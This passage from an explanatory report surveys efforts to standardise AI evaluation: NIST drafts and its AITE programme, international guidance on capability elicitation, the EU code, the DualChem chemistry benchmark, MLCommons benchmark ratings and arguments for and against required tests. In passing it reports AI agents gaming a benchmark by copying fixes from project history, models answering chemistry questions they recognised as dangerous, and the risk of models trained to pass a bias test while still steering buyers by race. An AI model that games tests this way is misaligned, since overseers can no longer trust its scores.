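NIST has since published more drafts about method. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives organisations a four-stage procedure for designing their own assessments. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on measuring *uplift*, the help that AI gives people beyond what they could already do. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. NIST AI 800-3, the report on statistical models, covers how to analyse scores.

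One reason to prefer methods is that AI has too many uses for one body to test. NIST has evaluated AI since the late 1960s, starting with fingerprint identification, and has run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems. Even so, it says it can't address every application individually and wants to develop tests where the need is greatest. Methods also last longer than tests. Reporting a margin of error will still be good advice when today's benchmarks are saturated.

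Similar work is under way on formal international standards. The standards bodies ISO and IEC have a shared vocabulary for trustworthy technology, ISO/IEC TS 5723, which defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that NIST's draft adapts its definition of robustness from the same vocabulary. NIST has also outlined a "zero draft", a starting text for a possible standard on testing AI. This too would standardise the method, with one clause to help organisations define their objectives, turn them into requirements and decide which requirements a test can check.

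### What the international guidance covers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government AI institutes that the US helped found in 2024. Its ten members include the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on NIST AI 800-2 and still links to the January draft. It is meant for outside evaluators who run tests built by others.

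The guidance goes into most detail on *capability elicitation*, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. Evaluators who make these adjustments on the same questions they use for the final score will overestimate the model. The network therefore suggests dividing a benchmark into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for trying things out;
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompts and settings;
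- 20–30% for the final score.

Setting questions aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so only about 40 to 59 would count towards the final score. For a model that answers 80% of them correctly, the margin of error would be 10 to 12 points, compared with less than 6 if all 198 counted. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning questions matters more. But no split of a small benchmark leaves plenty of questions for both tuning and scoring.

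Other practices would catch faults that have already misled testers. Evaluators should label each version of a test, keep full logs, check AI judges against human ones and search the logs for cheating. They should also compare early results with published scores, because a large gap may mean the hosting service is running the model incorrectly. If SWE-bench Pro's users had routinely searched their logs, they might have noticed sooner that some models were copying fixes from the project's history.

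The guidance won't make all scores comparable. The network wants evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, but it allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Two evaluators could therefore follow the guidance and publish different scores for the same model. This flexibility is reasonable because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. But a buyer who wants a simple ranking would still need a common test with fixed settings.

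The network leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results. It also excludes:

- tests of agents;
- attempts to get past a model's safeguards;
- assessments that need specialist judges;
- tests of how a model tends to behave;
- studies of uplift.

The most serious exclusion for anyone choosing a coding tool is agents, because SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench both test them. Many of the practices still apply to agents, and for the rest the network refers readers to other sources, including Zhu and colleagues' checklist. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), further guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

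### The EU asks for three qualities

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. The network's guidance notes that the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the result isn't caused by faults in the test), external validity (the result also holds in real conditions) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same result).

A score can be reproducible and still lack both kinds of validity, like the do-nothing agent's 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks.

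Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and following the code is one way to show that they comply. The three requirements describe a good evaluation but don't specify which benchmark to run.

### AITE: a public examination for AI

NIST is also building a standard test, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which runs models on data that developers can't see. NIST (2026) published the programme's road map in July. AITE resembles the speech tests of the 1980s, with NIST again as referee. The main difference is that outside organisations can supply the questions.

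Anyone who accepts the rules can apply to take part as a *data provider* or a *model provider*. A data provider submits an unpublished dataset and a task, and in return learns how well leading models do on it. A model provider submits a model and sees how it compares with others on the same data. In the early phases, NIST chooses datasets by how easy they would be to add and how much impact they are likely to have. It tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.

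The first three tests, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes, all require a model to interpret images:

| Field | What the model has to do | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum devices | Judge whether a measurement shows no quantum dot, one or two | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genetics | Perform a basic step in checking genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognise an emergency or similar event | 3,000 | Detection cost, which counts misses and false alarms |

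So far the programme has produced little. It launched with results from a single model, listed as "Example Model 1". The quantum task requires a model to give probabilities for the three possible answers, and a lower error is better. NIST's *AITE Test Results* reports that this model has a mean squared error of 0.27 on the task, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.30.

A simple baseline for the example model's error of 0.27 is an uninformed guess that gives each of the three answers a probability of one third. If the measure averages the squared errors over the three probabilities, the guess would have an error of at most 0.22, so the model did worse. If the measure adds the squared errors, the guess could have an error as high as 0.67, and the model did much better. Printing this baseline next to the results would save readers the calculation.

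NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields. It will publish a leaderboard showing each model's name and the uncertainty of its score. NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do equally well on new tasks, since the programme has few tasks so far. They also say that a good result isn't an endorsement.

AITE's secrecy protects it from contamination but will probably slow its adoption. Anyone can download and run MMLU, but a developer has to submit its model to NIST and wait its turn to be tested on AITE. NIST promises to protect submitted models as controlled government information, but some companies may still hesitate to submit them. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

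### A chemistry test for the government

NIST's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also helped to create a single benchmark with Scale AI, its partner since 2025 under a joint research agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes their first product, DualChem, which has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale AI keeps the data private.

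Scale AI tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so that difference is real. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

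A government couldn't simply set a pass mark for this test, because a high score means the model is more useful both to an honest chemist and to somebody making a weapon. Max Fenkell, who leads Scale AI's policy work, says the government must interpret the results and make the policy decisions. He also says the company could easily build such tests in any other field the government cares about.

### How MLCommons decides

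MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, comes closest to turning shared tests into formal standards. Working groups of its members agree on the tasks and rules of its benchmarks. Companies are not legally required to enter an MLPerf round, but those that do must follow the rules.

The consortium's science group has a different scheme, in which it rates benchmarks that other people have built. Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues (2025), in *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology*, explain that anyone can propose a benchmark for the group's catalogue. The working group reviews it and gives it up to five points on each of six criteria:

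| Criterion | What earns points |
|---|---|
| Software | Complete, documented code that runs without changes |
| Problem | A clear task, with any limits on speed or power |
| Dataset | Data that others can find, access and reuse, with separate training and test sets |
| Metrics | Well-defined measures that capture how good a solution is |
| Reference solution | A public, documented solution that others can study |
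| Documentation | A clear explanation of the task and its purpose, and an academic paper |

The group endorses a benchmark that averages at least 4.5, which takes at least 27 of the 30 points. In the 2025 catalogue, 18 of roughly 73 entries qualified. These 18 come from ten sources because several datasets supply more than one task.

Of five well-known benchmarks in the catalogue, only ARC qualified:

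| Benchmark | Average rating | Endorsed? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science questions from 2018 | 4.83 | Yes |
| MMLU | 3.83 | No |
| GPQA | 3.83 | No |
| FrontierMath | 2.50 | No |
| AIME | 2.33 | No |

AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond were the two most popular benchmarks in the releases of 2025, so a benchmark can be popular without being endorsed. But the ratings don't prove that these are bad tests. Most of the points are for good packaging, such as software and a reference solution, which a school mathematics contest has no reason to include. FrontierMath probably lost points for keeping most of its problems private, although this protects it from contamination.

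The scheme is weakest on construct validity. Two of the five points for metrics depend on whether they capture a solution's performance. A benchmark with precisely defined metrics that completely fail to do so could still earn every other point, average 4.67 and receive the endorsement. The scheme gives no separate points for an accurate answer key, freedom from contamination or enough difficulty to tell current models apart. A minimum score on each criterion would fix part of this, because excellent documentation could no longer make up for bad metrics.

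The MLCommons science group also rates its own work. Four of the seven entries with a perfect score are the group's benchmarks, and two of the people behind the rating scheme had helped describe them in an earlier paper. The benchmarks may have scored well because the group built them to the standard it later wrote down. Outside reviewers could check whether the scores are deserved by rating those four entries themselves.

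### The case for a required test

A required test would give buyers a score for every competing product under the same conditions, which release tables rarely provide. Public agencies could also refer to a common test when they buy software, so each office wouldn't have to decide which of the suppliers' chosen benchmarks to believe.

Small buyers would probably gain the most. A set of 100 expert-written tasks might cost $400,000, which is too much for one clinic, but 200 clinics could share it for $2,000 each. Even a free benchmark requires staff who can run it properly. The network's guidance is of limited help because it leaves open which practices evaluators should prioritise when they can't afford them all.

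Civil rights groups make a different argument, that testers who can choose what to measure may never look for the harms that matter most to the people affected. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations note that government agencies already use AI in housing, healthcare, benefits and the courts, often without adequate evaluation.

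The alliance had tested whether language models show racial bias when they recommend homes. A central concern was *steering*, or directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. One test for steering is to send a model two requests that differ only in a clue to the buyer's race and compare its recommendations. Even a carefully run general test of knowledge or reasoning wouldn't reveal this problem.

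The groups want mandatory assessment of discriminatory outputs wherever civil rights law applies. They also ask NIST to support public benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending, employment and criminal justice. This is a good argument for requiring certain *kinds* of test. But NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a legislature or regulator would have to make any such requirement binding.

### The case against

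The most obvious danger is that developers will train their models to score well on the test. The civil rights groups themselves warn that evaluation frameworks often become targets for optimisation. Developers would have a stronger incentive to do this if they needed a certain score to sell their products.

If the required housing test indicates race only through a published list of names, a developer could train its model to treat those names equally. The model might still steer buyers by race when they mention their current postcode or church. Regularly replacing the clues to race and keeping the new ones private would make it harder to train a model just to pass the test. Outsiders would then be less able to check the test, so an independent auditor would need access to it.

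Formal procedures can also be too slow for AI. NIST released its draft in January 2026. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February and had withdrawn the recommendation by 8 July. International guidance issued later that month still relied on NIST's January draft. If a public body had chosen a required coding test in March, it might well have picked SWE-bench Pro, and companies would still have had to report results on it after OpenAI stopped recommending it.

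A formal test doesn't have to change this slowly. MLCommons, for example, can replace an MLPerf benchmark between rounds. A law could require the current edition of a test and leave updates to a technical body, which would need a permanent budget. The housing alliance found that its evaluation could stop working if a company withdrew the AI model used as the judge. A required test with an AI judge would have the same risk.

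Updating the test raises the question of who controls it. Large developers can afford to send experts to every meeting, and they know which tasks their models do well on. Companies that build tests may also have interests of their own. Scale AI, for example, wants to build more tests for the government and also sells training data to AI developers. This doesn't show that DualChem favours anyone, but a government that depends on one supplier for many required tests would find it hard to judge the quality of its work.

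Public consultation offers some protection, since anybody can comment and 18 civil society groups did. But CAISI said it didn't plan to publish the comments on NIST AI 800-2. Unless commenters publish their own letters or somebody obtains them under disclosure rules, outsiders can't easily see whose advice the final version follows.

### One score, or several?

The Princeton researchers take no position on a required test, but their comment shows why a single average would be a poor basis for one. They measured 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually with five attempts at each task, and found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily.

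Suppose two agents each average 70% on the same 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70, while the second has a 70% chance of solving each one. If they attempt every task five times, the first will solve 70 tasks on all five attempts and the second only about 17. A company can keep the first agent away from the 30 tasks it can't do, but it can't know which task the second will fail next.

The researchers want NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right. They divide it into four parts:

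- *consistency*, or whether repeated attempts give the same result;
- *robustness*, or whether the agent copes with reworded requests and technical faults;
- *predictability*, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail;
- *safety*, or how much harm its failures do.

Measuring all of this takes repeated runs and deliberate changes to the tasks, so a required test would cost several times as much as one that records a single attempt. It would also need an especially accurate answer key, because an agent that is confident and right appears overconfident when the key is wrong. When the researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent's predictability score improved.

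The right pass mark also depends on how people will use the system. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough if a person checks its work, but not if it acts alone. The researchers point to aviation, where the reliability a system must demonstrate depends on the consequences of failure. A regulator using a customer-service test could likewise accept occasional mistakes from an agent that drafts refunds for an employee to approve, but demand a much lower error rate from one that pays refunds itself.
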